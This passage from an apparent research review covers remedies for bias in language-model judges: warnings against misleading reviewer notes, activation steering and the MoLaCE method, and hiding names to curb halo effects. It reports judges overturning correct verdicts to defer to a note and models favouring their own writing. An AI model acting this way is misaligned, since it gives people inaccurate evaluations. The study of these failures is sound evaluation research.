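They tried these only on Sonnet 4.6. Without any remedy, the note overturned 18% of its correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. (These rates differ from the 11% and 33% for Sonnet 4.6 in the main test, so what follows is approximate.) If H is the harmful flip rate, G is the helpful one, and the judge is right about 75% of the work without a note, its accuracy with the note is

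0.75 × (1 − H) + 0.25 × G

| Remedy | Harmful flips (%) | Helpful flips (%) | Estimated accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| One-line warning | 5 | 12 | 74 |
| Evidence checklist | 16 | 19 | 68 |
| Written advice | 8 | 13 | 72 |
| Second pass on "fail" verdicts | 16 | 29 | 70 |

The one-line warning worked best and added almost no overhead. The checklist reduced harmful flips slightly but probably made the judge less accurate, because it prevented more corrections than mistakes. It is also poorly suited to the main failure. The judge that counted all 200 customer records and then deferred to the expert could have filled in a checklist perfectly, since it already had the evidence. It lacked a reason to trust that evidence over the note.

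The researchers wrote the warning and the advice knowing what kind of note they had to counter, so both might work less well against an unexpected influence. Under the earlier assumptions about a real reviewer, the warning would improve accuracy only if the reviewer were right less than about 68% of the time. A team with a more accurate reviewer could easily make its judge less accurate by telling it to ignore the reviewer.

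Brown and colleagues conclude that the judge should credit a note when the judge's own investigation confirms it. This could be tried by having the judge record a verdict before it sees the note. But Gemma became much less likely to change an answer when it could see that answer, so an early verdict might block good corrections along with bad ones.

### Steering a model's internal activity

Warnings don't help with every bias. In Huang and colleagues' tests, prompts written to counter a bias raised a score for ignoring the order of options by 40.5% compared with biased prompts, but lowered accuracy on judgement tasks such as anchoring by 4.4%. Steering is an alternative that changes the model's calculations instead of its instructions. A model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Researchers steer it by adding a fixed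 list of numbers to the activations at one layer, or subtracting it from them.

Huang and colleagues found their list by comparing activations for prompts that encouraged a bias with activations for prompts that discouraged it. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of activation apart 97.8% of the time, but it may have detected the prompts' wording rather than the bias. The two kinds of prompt used different phrases, such as "often provide" in one and "do not reliably predict" in the other.

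Steering along these directions reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%. However, this was only 1.6% more than steering along random directions did, so much of the benefit may have come from disturbing the model in any direction. On 25 tests of general ability, steering lowered Llama's average score by less than a percentage point, but steering against judgement biases lowered Qwen's by 19 points.

Kim and Torr designed a more flexible method, MoLaCE, for questions whose wording suggests an answer. It works like this:

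1. The researchers take a few pairs of prompts that differ in slant. For instance, one asks what evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful and the other asks what evidence challenges it. They average the differences between the activations for each pair, which gives a direction v.
2. When the model answers a new question, the software runs several versions of it. Each version adds αv to the activations at a middle layer, where α ranges from −3 to 3. At α = 0 the model is unchanged.
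3. The software measures how closely the prompt's activations line up with v, and uses this to give each version a weight. The weights add up to 1.
4. For each token of the answer, the software averages the versions' probabilities using these weights, and the model continues from the result.

If three versions gave the word "safe" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the combined probability would be 0.475. Kim and Torr use several versions because no single α works for every question. In Llama 3.1 8B, each fixed setting was right on 17% to 38% of questions, but for about 70% of questions at least one setting was right. Equal weights did badly, so the weighting matters. Their explanation of the weighting is a little confusing, because the formula gives more weight to pushes in the same direction as the prompt's slant, which should strengthen the slant, yet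 the version that did best is labelled "neutralize".

The next table shows accuracy before and after MoLaCE. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The last column counts only questions that the model got right with the original wording and both slanted wordings.

| Model and test | Original wording (%) | Negatively slanted wording (%) | All three wordings (%) |
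|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 64 → 74 | 52 → 79 | 30 → 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 49 → 51 | 43 → 52 | 4 → 23 |
| Phi-3 Mini, TruthfulQA | 27 → 45 | 21 → 43 | 21 → 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63 → 67 | 64 → 67 | 59 → 50 |

MoLaCE made Mistral more accurate with each of the three wordings of a question and much more consistent across them. Debate between four copies of Mistral had the opposite effect on these questions, lowering the share it answered correctly with all three wordings from 30% to 12%.

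The last two rows are harder to reconcile with Kim and Torr's claim that MoLaCE consistently reduces confirmation bias. Llama became more accurate on MMLU with each of the three wordings, but it answered fewer questions correctly in all three, so its answers depended more on the wording than before. Similarly, nearly all the questions Phi got right with the negative slant before MoLaCE were ones it also got right with the other wordings, but only about half were afterward. MoLaCE improved both models' accuracy, apparently without making them less sensitive to the slant.

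The experiment tested three small models on single questions, so it doesn't show what would happen to an agent that searches. A developer also needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models that run on somebody else's computers.

### Remedies for halo effects

When a name causes the halo, the simplest remedy is to hide it. Hiding names clearly made a difference in Saraf and colleagues' blog-post experiment, but it didn't make the judges neutral. Without labels, each of the three models still picked its own posts about half the time, compared with the 33% expected if it treated the three authors equally. The other judges rarely chose Gemini's posts, so quality probably doesn't explain why Gemini chose them. A model may favour writing that resembles its own, whether or not the writing is labelled.

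Hiding a name can also remove useful information, such as a famous investor's backing when the model is forecasting whether a business will succeed. A sensible design would hide the backer while the model scores the writing, then reveal the backer for the forecast.

When the halo comes from part of the work itself, such as an essay's fluent prose, the experimenter can't remove the source as they could a name. They can instead have the model score each quality in a separate call, which halved the halo in Sunkavalli's study. However, the model can still form the same overall impression each time it reads the work.

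Employers could give the model only what it needs for each score. A hiring agent could rate an applicant's code in one call without seeing the covering letter, and rate the letter in another. The letter then cannot affect the score for the code, although the quality of the comments in the code still might.

Halo studies often report the correlation between scores, but a low correlation doesn't show that the scores are accurate. A model that scored every quality at random would have a correlation of about zero. Scoring each quality separately is worth the extra effort only if the scores also get closer to the real quality of the work, or if the agent chooses better applicants.
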